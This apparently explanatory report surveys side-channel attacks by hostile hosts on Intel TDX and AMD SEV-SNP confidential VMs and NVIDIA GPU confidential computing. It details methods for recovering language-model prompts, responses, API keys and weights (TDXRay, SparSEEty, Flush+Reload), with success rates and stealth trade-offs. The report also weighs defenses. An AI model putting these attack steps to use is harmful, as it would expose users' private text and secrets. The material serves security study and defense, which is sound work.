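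In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2026) combined cache timing with page faults on AMD processors. A fault identified the page, and cache timing then showed which of its 64 lines the guest had used. Initially, fast and slow reads differed by only about 40 processor cycles, which made the results noisy. The researchers then used a host setting to keep their data out of the large shared cache. Any of their data that the guest pushed out had to come back from main memory, which increased the difference to more than 700 cycles. Another tenant couldn't do this, because it requires control of the host.

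Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues found in *TDXploit* (2025) that a TDX host can use an instruction to remove the cache line for any address in a guest's memory. The instruction's timing reveals whether the line was in the cache. They recovered a full key for AES, a standard cipher, from measurements of 8,986 encryptions.

### TDXRay's four measurements

Hornetz and colleagues built TDXRay from four ways of measuring a TDX guest's memory use. One of them, SEPTrace, uses the page-blocking commands. The other three can detect the use of a single 64-byte line.

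Load+Probe shows how a host that can't read a guest's memory can still tell whether the guest has read or written it. On TDX, each memory address carries a number that selects an encryption key. If the host reads a guest's address with the wrong key number, it receives only zeros. But the caches can't hold the same address under two key numbers at once, so the processor must first remove the guest's copy, which takes time.

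If the guest hadn't used the cache line, the host's read took about 350 cycles, as long as an ordinary read from main memory. On a Xeon 6736P, the read took at least 150 cycles longer if the guest had read the line, and longer still if the guest had written to it. Writes probably add more delay because the processor must save a changed line to main memory before discarding it. A line the guest has only read already matches the copy in main memory, so the processor can discard it without saving it.

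Load+Probe works from any core. On the guest's own core, the host can also replace the timer with performance counters that record the conflict between the two copies, which makes the results more reliable.

TSX-Probe uses a transaction, a group of memory operations that either all take effect or all get undone. The host's transaction fails if it reads a line that the guest has in the core's fastest cache, so the host can tell whether the line is there without timing anything. MWAIT-Probe uses an instruction that puts a core to sleep until something accesses a chosen address. This works on a guest's private memory, so the guest's access can wake the host's core.

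In Google's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) warned about page blocking, the sleep instruction and the key-number conflict before TDX went on general sale, but they had no TDX machine on which to test the attacks. Hornetz and colleagues made the attacks work on three generations of Xeon processor, then recovered users' prompts from a language model.

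To compare the three cache methods, they attacked a version of AES that OpenSSL disables by default because of its known side channels. This version looks up values in a table of 256 entries. In the first round of encryption, one lookup uses position

i = p ⊕ k

where p is a byte of the message, k is a byte of the secret key and ⊕ is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each entry is 4 bytes long, so a 64-byte line holds 16 entries, and the line number gives the upper four bits of i. A host that knows p can then calculate the upper four bits of k. It has to observe many encryptions, because each one also uses the table for other lookups.

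| Method | Encryptions per value of p | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load+Probe with a timer | 2,000 | 99.4% | 1.84 seconds |
| Load+Probe with a performance counter | 100 | 100% | 0.17 seconds |
| TSX-Probe | 100 | 100% | 0.09 seconds |
| MWAIT-Probe | 5,000 | 97.7% | 0.24 seconds |

The test recovered only part of one key byte, and the researchers assumed that the host already knew the table's location. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the methods, but they don't show how long it would take to steal a whole key. MWAIT-Probe was the least accurate and used 16 cores at once, but it causes no page faults, so it is harder for a guest to notice.

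### Performance counters

Performance counters can show how many branches a program takes. A branch is a point where the program chooses between two sequences of instructions. If the example program uses a branch to choose between A and B, the counts may reveal the bit. If it calculates the entry's address from the bit instead, it runs the same instructions for both values of the bit, so the branch counts match.

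On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can read these counts unless the Zen 5 feature that hides them is enabled. *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that this feature is not yet widely used.

TDX turns the counters off when a guest starts running, but this doesn't fully protect the guest. In *TELESCOPE*, Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss (2026) found eight counters on fifth-generation Xeon processors that cover both hardware threads of a core. A host running on one thread could use them to watch a guest on the other. The researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key with less than one wrong bit on average. They also leaked guest memory at 52.6 bits per second by measuring instructions that the processor had started early and then abandoned.

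### Changes in ciphertext

On AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, the host can read a guest's encrypted memory and compare it over time. SNPeek saves all 256 of a page's 16-byte blocks before the guest writes to the page, then checks which have changed. If a program reads one of two values, A or B, the read itself changes nothing in memory. But if the program stores the result in the same place each time, the host can tell from the ciphertext there whether the program read the same value as last time, provided that A and B differ. TDX blocks this method because the host can't read the ciphertext.

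Equal values at different addresses normally have different ciphertext, but Yan, Huang and colleagues get around this with Relocate-Vote, an attack that misuses AMD's command for moving a guest's pages. If the host moves two pages through the same physical location, it can compare their ciphertext, even if the guest never writes to them. By doing this for many pages, the host can learn how often each value occurs. These frequencies can reveal a value if the host knows which values are common in the guest's data.

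### Prefetchers

A prefetcher is a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next and loads it into the cache early. It bases its predictions on records of earlier reads, and programs that share a core may share these records. The GhostFetch attack uses them against SEV-SNP guests. According to AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack* (2025), the host can test whether the guest read an expected address, or read addresses an expected distance apart.

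The host could therefore test whether the program read A. GhostFetch needs several runs with the same secret, so it is less useful against a secret that the guest uses only once. AMD acknowledged that the method could reveal secrets that affect branches or memory accesses, but said in October 2025 that the researchers had found no new prefetchers or security implications.

### Single-stepping

A host that single-steps a guest can count the instructions the guest executes. It can also check the cache immediately after the program reads A or B, before other activity changes the cache.

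Single-stepping is slow. In one SNPeek test, a program that normally took 0.46 milliseconds took 0.56 seconds when the host tracked its page faults and 8.67 seconds when the host also single-stepped it. SEV-SNP doesn't prevent single-stepping, but it offers guests a trusted clock, which can help them notice unusually frequent interrupts, as *TrEEStealer* explains.

Intel has had to revise its protection against single-stepping repeatedly. The first version measured the time between interruptions. If they seemed too frequent, the TDX module let the guest run a random number of instructions before returning control to the host. *TDXdown* (2024) describes two ways around this. The host could slow the processor so that single steps looked like normal running time, or it could count the guest's instructions by observing the protection itself.

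According to *TDXDown* (2024), Intel announced a fix for the first problem in module version 1.5.06 but called the second out of scope. The new version counted instructions instead of measuring time. *TDXploit* then showed that guests on the same core shared the module's random number generator. By running its own guest on that core, a host could predict how many instructions the module would let the victim run. The attack could take one step every 3.7 milliseconds with over 99.99% accuracy, which is better than the researchers achieved without the protection.

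In August 2025, Intel (2025) credited the same researchers with reporting a predictable random-number seed. It listed TDX module versions before 1.5.16 as affected on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, and versions before 2.0.8 on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Even without the fix, the protection slows attackers. SNPeek recorded 1.6 million single steps in its 8.67-second test on AMD. At TDXploit's speed, the same number would take more than an hour and a half, so an ordinary timeout might stop the attack.

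The table shows how far each platform protects against these measurements.

| Channel | Finest detail | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk and network | One request | Allowed | Allowed |
| Page allocation | Amount of memory in use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Page faults | One page | Allowed through the TDX module | Allowed |
| Cache state | 64 bytes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Performance counters | Number of events | Blurred; some core-wide counters still leak | Allowed unless the Zen 5 protection is on |
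| Ciphertext changes | 16 bytes | Blocked | Allowed unless the Zen 5 protection is on |
| Prefetchers | One memory read | GhostFetch did not target TDX | Allowed |
| Single-stepping | One instruction | Blurred | Allowed, but guests may detect it |

### Does constant-time code solve the problem?

AMD and Intel recommend constant-time code, which must not use a secret to choose instructions or memory addresses and must avoid operations whose duration depends on a secret. Code is called data-oblivious if its memory accesses look the same whatever data it processes.

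The example program could meet these requirements by always reading both entries and calculating

result = A ⊕ (m ∧ (A ⊕ B))

Here ∧ is AND, which gives 1 only where both bits are 1. The mask m is all 0s if the secret bit is 0, which makes the result A, and all 1s if the secret bit is 1, which makes the result B. The program runs the same instructions and reads the same addresses in both cases, so page faults, cache state, branch counts and single-stepping no longer reveal the bit.

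Ciphertext can still reveal secrets to the host, even when a program runs in constant time. *Zebrafix* (2025) gives the example of a program that swaps two values only if a secret bit is 1. To hide its choice, a constant-time version always writes both values back to memory. If the bit is 0, each value returns to its original location and the ciphertext stays the same, but if the bit is 1, the values change places and the ciphertext changes. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues found a similar leak on SEV-SNP in a constant-time version of oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which record a program is reading.

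Cipherfix can hide these changes, but *CipherGuard* (2025) reports that even Cipherfix's most efficient version makes programs 2.4 to 16.8 times slower on average.

Large tables are also hard to protect, because reading every entry for each lookup takes too long. Hornetz and colleagues tried a data-oblivious structure for the 128,000-entry vocabulary of the language model Llama 3.2. Lookups took 52 to 369 times as long as with an ordinary table, but still only microseconds, much less time than the model needs to answer a short prompt. The researchers measured this on a desktop processor, so the slowdown inside a TDX guest may differ. But the result suggests that protection is practical when programmers know which small part of a program leaks.

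Developers of a large program often don't know which of its operations depend on secrets, because all of its input may be secret. For example, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues found a leak in TensorFlow Federated, which Google uses to find common entries in data from many people's phones. The program's behavior depended on the data, so a host could learn about individual contributions.

Some guests also run untrusted code. In another SNPeek test, a malicious query inside the guest varied its memory use to send data to the host at 497 kilobits per second. Advising programmers to write constant-time code doesn't help here, because whoever wrote the query wants it to leak data.

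### Limiting what a leak reveals

When hiding everything costs too much, a program can add randomness to what the host observes. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect those observations. Let X and X′ be two sets of inputs that differ in one person's data, and V(X) what the host observes when the guest processes X. For every set Y of possible observations, the program must satisfy

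P[V(X) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · P[V(X′) ∈ Y] + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Suppose the host knows that someone's input is one of two equally likely values. Without any leak, it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues prove that the leak can add at most (e^ε − 1)/4 + δ/2 to that chance. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the host would guess correctly at most 67% of the time. That may be acceptable for a survey answer, but not for each bit of an encryption key.

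### What hardware could change

According to Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 removes a leak that takes substantial resources to fix in software, and a guest's owner can require the feature before the guest will start.

For TDX, Hornetz and colleagues propose adding the key number to the information that caches use to identify a line. The host's and guest's copies could then coexist in the cache, which would stop Load+Probe and TSX-Probe. The change wouldn't stop Prime+Probe, because the host and guest would still compete for cache space.

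Intel could stop SEPTrace by letting customers turn off page blocking. Hornetz and colleagues argue that many guests don't need it, although cloud providers would lose some freedom to reclaim memory and move those guests.

A less restrictive option is to tell the guest when the host has interrupted it. SGX has had this feature, called AEX-Notify, since 2023, and *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* proposes an equivalent for TDX. The guest could load sensitive pages in advance, or shut down after too many faults. The limit would be hard to choose because some faults are normal. It also wouldn't protect the two-entry table if A and B were on different pages, since a single fault would reveal the bit.

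## Can a host recover prompts, responses or model weights?

Researchers have recovered prompts and responses from language models in Intel TDX guests, and weights from smaller neural networks in other TEEs. Most of these attacks work because a program reads different parts of memory for different data, as with the two-entry table.

Language models once seemed resistant to side channels, as Jo and colleagues point out, because they do nearly the same calculations in the same order whatever the user writes. There are some exceptions:

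- The tokenizer looks up pieces of the user's text in a table to find their token numbers.
- The model uses each token number to fetch a row from its embedding table, which holds the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.
- Some servers save time by not reading the weights of neurons (the model's basic calculating units) that a token doesn't activate.

A host that can tell which entries, rows or neurons the guest used can often work out the text.

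### TDXRay and the lookup of "Hello World"

Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models. Its tokenizer keeps the vocabulary in a hash map, where a hash function assigns each piece of text to a bucket that holds a short list of entries. The tokenizer reads through the list until it finds the matching entry, which contains the token number. The hash function and most vocabularies are public, so an attacker can work out in advance which entries each bucket contains.

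In the researchers' example, the user sends "Hello World", which the tokenizer splits into "Hello" and " World", with a space at the start of the second token:

1. "Hello" belongs to bucket 2,813. The tokenizer reads the first entry there, "PAINT", which doesn't match, and then the second, "Hello", which does.
2. The tokenizer uses a page that it needs after every lookup. The host takes this as a sign that the lookup has finished.
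3. " World" belongs to bucket 3,642. The tokenizer reads " Gener" and "thereum" before it finds " World" in third place.
4. The tokenizer uses the same page as in step 2, so the host knows that this lookup has finished too.

The host sees only which pages and 64-byte cache lines the guest has used, not the words themselves. The last cache lines in step 1 could belong to either "Hello" or its neighbor in memory, "fection". But "fection" is in bucket 1,712, and the tokenizer has just read "PAINT" from bucket 2,813, so the word must be "Hello". If the match is the first entry in its bucket, the host has no earlier entry to rule out the neighbor and has to guess. The researchers' rule for guessing is right in most cases.

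Real traces are messier because the tokenizer also tries many pieces of text that it doesn't use, such as "le" and "ea" from "Please". If a piece isn't in the vocabulary, the host mistakenly records the last entry in that bucket. But after llama.cpp chooses the tokens for a line of text, it looks them up in order, so the whole line appears in one stretch of the trace. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick out those stretches.

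The host must first find where the guest stores its vocabulary. The guest's memory pages are in unpredictable places, but each vocabulary entry always has the same position within its page. The host therefore needs to locate only one token per page, or 2,175 tokens for Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,256. For each one, it sends prompts that repeat the token and checks which page the guest uses more often as the repetitions increase. This took about 4,000 prompts and six hours.

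The locations stay the same until the server program restarts. An operator could restart it every few hours to make the host begin again, but this may not help for long, because Hornetz and colleagues outline a faster method that tests 50 tokens at a time and needs only about 120 prompts.

### How much TDXRay recovered

The test guest had one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, on an Intel Xeon 6736P. It ran versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with about 1 billion parameters each. The researchers sent it 500 questions from a public dataset, and the host observed the guest processing each question once. They assumed that the host had already located the vocabulary.

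They scored each recovered prompt P′ against the original P with

similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|)

where d is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and |P| is the length of P. A perfect copy scores 100%.

In a second test, the guest processed 500 made-up customer profiles. The researchers counted a success only if the attack's raw output contained the exact card or social security number.

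| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, 500 questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with social security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Average time to tokenize a question under observation | 62.1 milliseconds | 346 milliseconds |

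The attack recovered home addresses less often because they are longer and leave more room for error. Many of the errors were trivial, such as "Ave/" instead of "Ave.", so the strict scoring undercounts the addresses a thief could use. A user would hardly notice the delay.

The test ran the whole model on the CPU, but moving it to a GPU wouldn't normally prevent the attack, because tokenization usually stays on the CPU.

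The TDXRay researchers notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025, but they haven't shown that the attack works on any of these companies' services. They tested only Intel processors, and their measurement methods rely on features of Intel's hardware (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026, project website). An AMD guest running the same tokenizer is probably vulnerable too, since the SNPeek researchers could also identify individual pages and cache lines in AMD guests.

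TDXRay also predicts that the attack will work on responses, but does not test this. To turn a response into text, llama.cpp uses each token number to look up an entry in a long array. Each entry is 40 bytes long, so the cache lines that the guest reads should reveal the exact entry. In their comparison of attacks, Jo and colleagues list TDXRay as recovering both prompts and responses, which overstates what it has demonstrated.

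### Hiding the tokenizer's lookups

As a defense, the guest can choose its hash function at random and keep it secret, so the attacker can't work out the buckets in advance. Hornetz and colleagues consider this incomplete, because an attacker might recover the secret or find a method that doesn't need it. For example, a host with query access could try sending known words and recording which memory the guest uses for each.

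They prefer the data-oblivious map from their desktop test. It is much slower than an ordinary table, but even at 10 microseconds per token, it would add only one second to a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

The map reserves the same amount of space for every token's text. Llama 3.2's longest token takes 128 bytes, but most are much shorter, so a smaller limit saves memory and time. A 32-byte limit excludes 3,976 tokens from the vocabulary, which made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. An 8-byte limit would exclude 10% of the tokens in the same text. The tokenizer would have to split each excluded token into shorter ones, so the model would receive slightly different input from what it saw in training.

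An oblivious map seems well worth the overhead, because it protects the step where the complete prompt would otherwise leak. It doesn't by itself hide the number of lookups, so the host could presumably still estimate a prompt's length.

Hornetz and colleagues also suggest that the guest watch for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses, but they haven't tested such a detector. Preparation for the attack should be easiest to detect, since it slows the model about tenfold and involves thousands of odd prompts, though the faster method would leave fewer signs. Detecting the theft of a single prompt is less useful, because tokenizing takes a fraction of a second, so the host may have the text before the guest can react.

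### How SparSEEty turns neuron activity into text

SparSEEty, the attack by Jo and colleagues, recovers responses as well as prompts. It targets servers that skip inactive neurons.

Many neurons pass their result through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The model then multiplies each neuron's output by a set of weights. If the output is 0, the product is also 0, so PowerInfer, the serving program in the study, saves time by not reading those weights. In the ReLU models the researchers measured, the average neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens, depending on the model.

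In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each neuron has 4,096 of these weights, stored in 2 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total. That is the size of two memory pages, so the host can use page faults to tell whether the guest used a particular neuron, without needing cache timing or single-stepping.

The host finds the pages that hold a neuron's weights while the model is loading. It watches disk requests to see when the guest fetches the part of the file that contains those weights, then uses page faults to follow the data from the bounce buffer into the guest's private memory.

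For each token, the host gets a pattern of 1s and 0s showing which monitored neurons were active. In principle, 15 neurons could distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the 32,000 in Llama 2's vocabulary, but different tokens often produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore monitored up to 100 neurons in the model's first layer, choosing the combination whose patterns varied most on Wikipedia text.

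The attacker then works through the patterns on their own copy of the model:

1. The attacker gives the model the tokens recovered so far, and it ranks every possible next token by probability.
2. The attacker checks the tokens in that order, calculating the pattern that each would produce.
3. The attacker accepts the first token whose pattern matches the one from the guest, and moves on to the next position.

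If "Paris" and "lettuce" produced the same pattern, for instance, the attacker would choose "Paris" after "The capital of France is". This makes the attack more accurate but its mistakes harder to notice. With 40 monitored neurons, the attack changed "19 April 1984" in one prompt to "19 April 2001". The recovered sentence reads naturally, so the attacker has no obvious reason to doubt the date.

### When SparSEEty works

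Jo and colleagues tested the attack on five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five collections of text that included medical and legal documents. They measured accuracy with BLEU, which compares short sequences of tokens and scores a perfect match as 1. When the attack monitored 100 neurons, it scored above 0.95 for every model and collection. It slowed the guest by 3.7% to 7.2%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation. Monitoring every neuron in the first layer would have slowed the guest by 33% to 114%.

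The attack depends on the server skipping neurons on the CPU. Two of the five models, Llama 2 and Gemma, rarely produce exact zeros, so the researchers changed PowerInfer to treat the weakest half of the activations in each layer as zero. Other researchers have proposed this to speed up such models, but the attack wouldn't work on a server that runs them normally.

The attacker's copy of the base model doesn't have to match the guest's model exactly. Companies often adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter. In tests with adapters that the attacker didn't have, four models still scored at least 0.98 when the host monitored 200 neurons. The fifth, OPT, scored 0.91 with 400 neurons.

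Some servers keep the busiest neurons on the GPU and leave the rest to the CPU. In tests, an attacker limited to the less active half still recovered the text perfectly for three models using 50 neurons. With 400 neurons, the attack scored 0.90 for Nemotron but only 0.03 for OPT. How much this split protects the text therefore depends on which neurons remain on the CPU.

The simplest defense is to stop skipping neurons, which can make the model up to twice as slow. An operator could instead shuffle the weights in the model file and encrypt it, so the host can't tell which page belongs to which neuron. A host that can send prompts could still work this out from how the guest responds to known text, because the arrangement stays the same between requests. Rearranging the weights continually would prevent that but add more overhead.

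On AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, turning off the skipping of inactive neurons may not be enough to protect prompts. Jo and colleagues report that the Relocate-Vote attack recovers partial information about a prompt from inactive neurons even when the server does not skip them.

### Attacks on embedding tables

An embedding table has one row for each token. The model reads a token's row when the token appears in the prompt or when the model generates the token and feeds it back as input. Observing which rows are read can therefore reveal both the prompt and the response. Two groups did this in 2025, but neither attacked a TEE. They used a program without administrator rights that ran on the same computer as the model.

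Both used Flush+Reload. The spy program opens the same model file as the victim, so the operating system gives both programs the same copy in memory. The spy removes a row from the cache, waits, then measures how long it takes to read the row again. A fast read means the model used that row in the meantime.

*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) monitored the entire vocabulary, while *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) found that monitoring about 200 tokens at a time gave the best balance. If the attacker monitors too many, a token's row may drop out of the cache before the attacker checks it again.

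| | Gao and colleagues | Adiletta and Sunar |
|---|---|---|
| Tested against a TEE | No | No |
| Tokens watched | Whole vocabulary | About 200 at a time for best results |
| Responses | 94.8% average similarity | Up to 40% of English text; 80–90% of an API key |
| Prompts | 82.7% average similarity | No separate result |

An API key, which works like a password for a program, is easier to steal than English prose because it uses fewer distinct tokens. Adiletta and Sunar calculate that watching the 1,250 most useful tokens would cover every part of a random key 83% of the time. The spy would recover the whole key at most that often, because they would also have to catch each token as it appeared.

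Prompts are harder to recover than responses because the model processes the tokens of a prompt together, which scrambles their order. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to put the words back in order, using the recovered response as a guide. This worked well for short prompts, but at about 200 tokens, the similarity between the recovered and original prompts fell to around a third. The recovered text usually still had the right meaning.

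Flush+Reload wouldn't work in the same way against a CVM, because the host and guest don't share a readable copy of the guest's memory. But TDXRay and TDXploit showed that a TDX host has other ways to detect which cache lines a guest uses. The host may not even need these methods. A row of Llama 2's embedding table takes up 8,192 bytes, the same as a neuron's weights in SparSEEty, so page faults should reveal which row the guest read. Jo and colleagues assume that the guest in their study already has a defense against this threat.

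One such defense is to calculate each token's row instead of looking it up. Another is to read the whole table for every token and keep only the row the model needs. For Llama 2, that means reading about 262 megabytes per token, which is only about 2% of the size of the model's weights. An ordinary server already reads nearly all of those weights for each new token. The percentage would be higher for a small model with a large vocabulary.

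Doing the lookup on the GPU also stopped the attack by Gao and colleagues against the Transformers library. The attack succeeded against the nine other programs they tested with a GPU, because those left the embedding table on the CPU. Neither GPU lookup nor the other two defenses would protect the tokenizer, so a service needs to protect both tokenization and the lookup.

### Stealing weights

Weights are harder for a host to recover, because a large model has billions of them and most don't affect which memory the program uses.

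Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, got around this by generating weights that would do the same job as the originals. They fed changes in a TEE's encrypted memory to a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another network. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim model's structure or have valid input data for it. The generated weights reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data. They may still differ from the originals, but that may not matter to a thief who wants to use the model. The researchers add that the stolen weights can help an attacker extract training data or find which bits to flip to damage the model.

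*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same channel to steal a neural network's inputs. Ciphertext hiding on AMD's Zen 5 processors should block both attacks, as should TDX.

A host can also recover weights almost exactly, at least from a small network. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a network with 11 inputs in an Intel SGX enclave. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a number called the bias and passes the sum to an activation function. Many activation functions calculate an exponential, and software libraries often use different code to do this for different ranges of numbers. A host that single-steps the enclave can see which code runs.

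In a simplified case, the attacker sets every input except one to 0. The sum is then w·x + b, where x is the remaining input, w is its weight and b is the bias. The attacker changes x until different code runs, which means that the sum has just crossed a known threshold. If it crosses threshold T₁ at input x₁ and threshold T₂ at x₂, then

w = (T₂ − T₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

b = T₁ − w·x₁

For example, if the thresholds are 0.35 and 1.04 and the code changes at inputs of 0.1 and 0.3, the weight is 0.69 / 0.2 = 3.45 and the bias is 0.005. Each query can halve the range in which a crossing might lie, so 20 queries can narrow it about a millionfold.

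Spielman and colleagues recovered the whole first layer with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per input for each weight. Older model-stealing attacks needed around 100 queries per parameter and access to the model's output probabilities. In deeper layers, Spielman's team recovered only some of the weights, and only under certain conditions.

Language models also use functions based on exponentials, so they may leak in a similar way. But the attack relies on setting an input to any chosen number, and a chatbot's user can only choose tokens, each of which sets thousands of numbers at once. An attacker would need another way to isolate a single weight.

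Some designs are vulnerable for a different reason. To save time, they keep only part of the model's work inside a TEE and send the rest to faster, unprotected hardware, using secret random values to disguise the data. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that reusing these secrets breaks the protection. As a simple illustration, if a guest hides two numbers a and b by adding the same secret r to both, an observer can subtract one result from the other:

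(a + r) − (b + r) = a − b

The secret disappears, and the observer learns the difference between the two numbers. The researchers recovered the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about six minutes, and their method also worked on models with 405 billion parameters. The attack doesn't use a side channel, so constant-time code wouldn't help. The designers would have to use fresh secrets each time or keep the whole model inside the TEE.

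None of these attacks copied a complete language model from a guest that protected the whole model. On current evidence, a hostile host threatens users' text more than it threatens a model owner's weights.

### Larger models and busier servers

The researchers ran TDXRay and SparSEEty on small models on their own machines, with one request at a time. A commercial service may run a far larger model for many users at once.

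A larger model should make little difference to TDXRay, because the tokenizer's work depends on the vocabulary, not the number of weights. Model size matters more for SparSEEty, because services are more likely to run large models entirely on GPUs. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of the model's parts. Jo and colleagues warn that the choice of parts also depends on the user's text, but they didn't test such a model.

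Simultaneous requests from several users could interfere with both attacks. TDXRay's test guest had one core, so it never tokenized two prompts at the same time. On a guest with several cores, lookups for different prompts would overlap, and when the host unblocked a page for one core, it could miss another core's use of that page.

SparSEEty can follow several cores working on one user's text, but servers often process tokens from different users as a batch. If the server reads a neuron's weights once for the whole batch, the host learns only that at least one token needed them. If a neuron is active for 10% of tokens, the chance that at least one of 32 unrelated tokens activates it is 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%, so the host would see its weights read for almost every batch of that size.

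A hostile host controls the network traffic, so it might get around this by sending the guest fewer requests at once. A service therefore shouldn't rely on being busy to protect its users, especially at night or on a lightly used server.

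## What changes when the model runs on a GPU?

Commercial services usually run large models on GPUs, and a CVM alone doesn't protect a GPU. Normally, the host can read a GPU's memory and change its settings. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC), which arrived with the Hopper generation, extends the CVM's protection to the GPU. It requires a CPU that supports Intel TDX or AMD SEV.

Customers can run existing programs on GPU-CC without changing them, but NVIDIA has published few details of how it works. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100, a Hopper GPU.

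### How the guest and the GPU connect

The guest and the GPU set up their connection in four steps:

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host from reading it.
2. NVIDIA's driver in the guest exchanges keys with a control processor on the GPU. This gives both sides a shared secret that the host can't work out by watching the exchange. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret, for different routes and directions.
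3. The guest requests an attestation report from the GPU. The GPU signs it with a key that depends on its firmware and on a secret fused into the chip. The guest checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the report's measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.
4. If everything matches, the guest marks the GPU as ready and starts work.

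Data then travels in both directions through bounce buffers, as described earlier. The GPU checks the ciphertext for tampering, then decrypts it into the protected region. Once a GPU computing unit has used the protected region, the hardware stops that unit from accessing any other memory, so a program can't accidentally write plaintext where the host could read it.

The third step depends on the guest's software. GPU-CC's development mode, which leaves performance counters on, also marks the GPU as ready from the start, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). Attestation would reveal this mode, but a guest that skipped attestation could send its data to such a GPU. Users therefore need to know that the guest's measured software performs this check.

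The host keeps some access so that it can manage the GPU. Gu and colleagues measured this access by reading the H100's 16-megabyte control area four bytes at a time. With GPU-CC off, about 8% of the locations returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, only 1,042 locations (0.02%) did. NVIDIA hasn't documented the function of every one of these, so outsiders can't tell whether any reveal something sensitive.

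### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

Both Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation encrypt data that crosses PCIe. They differ on NVLink, NVIDIA's faster connection between GPUs, and the difference matters when a model is too large for one GPU.

Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise this data. It added that equipment for recording the traffic may be hard to get because NVLink is proprietary. That isn't much reassurance against a well-funded attacker.

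Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but the software to use it came later. In August 2025, according to NVIDIA's release notes, each confidential guest could still use only one B200, the main data-center GPU of that generation. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with encrypted NVLink.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory, which Hopper leaves unencrypted inside the GPU package. Asad and Grunseid write that Blackwell keeps data encrypted in that memory, but their list of what the system encrypts includes only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for "GPU memories" in their white paper but don't explain which memories they mean.

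According to the release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts data moving to and from its memory chips, which are outside the GPU package. The notes include no such statement about the B200, whose memory is inside the package. The B200 therefore probably leaves its memory unencrypted, as Hopper does, although NVIDIA hasn't said so outright.

| Data | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
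|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Crossing NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted, in use by June 2026 | One GPU per guest as of August 2025 |
| In GPU memory | Plaintext inside the package | Probably plaintext inside the package | Encrypted outside the package |

An encryption key becomes less safe after very heavy use. The white paper says that NVIDIA's software replaces such keys automatically, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month say this didn't yet work on Blackwell or on multi-GPU Hopper systems. For the Hopper systems, NVIDIA warned that someone with privileged or physical access could collect ciphertext and try to break the key. Customers could get new keys only by shutting down the guest and starting it again.

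NVIDIA also plans to replace bounce buffers on Blackwell. The PCIe hardware would encrypt the data, and the GPU would read the guest's private memory directly, which should be faster. Linux 6.19 added initial support for this in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid's tests that June still used bounce buffers. For its next generation, NVIDIA advertises a single protected domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them (NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*).

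### Six routes between the CPU and the GPU

NVIDIA's software moves data between the guest and the GPU in several ways, many of which NVIDIA designed before GPU-CC existed. Gu and colleagues identified six routes and looked for leaks in each. Their adversary controls the host and its boot firmware, and can watch or change PCIe traffic. They tested one H100 at a time with guests on an AMD server, using driver versions 550 and 570.

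| Route | What GPU-CC protects | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents of commands and replies | Message headers and positions in the queue |
| Small memory transfers through that processor | Contents | Timing, which can reveal a transfer's size |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents | When a new error occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Data and most commands | Queue positions and progress signals of a setup channel |
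| Wiping memory after use | Commands, against tampering only | The commands and the signals that report completion |
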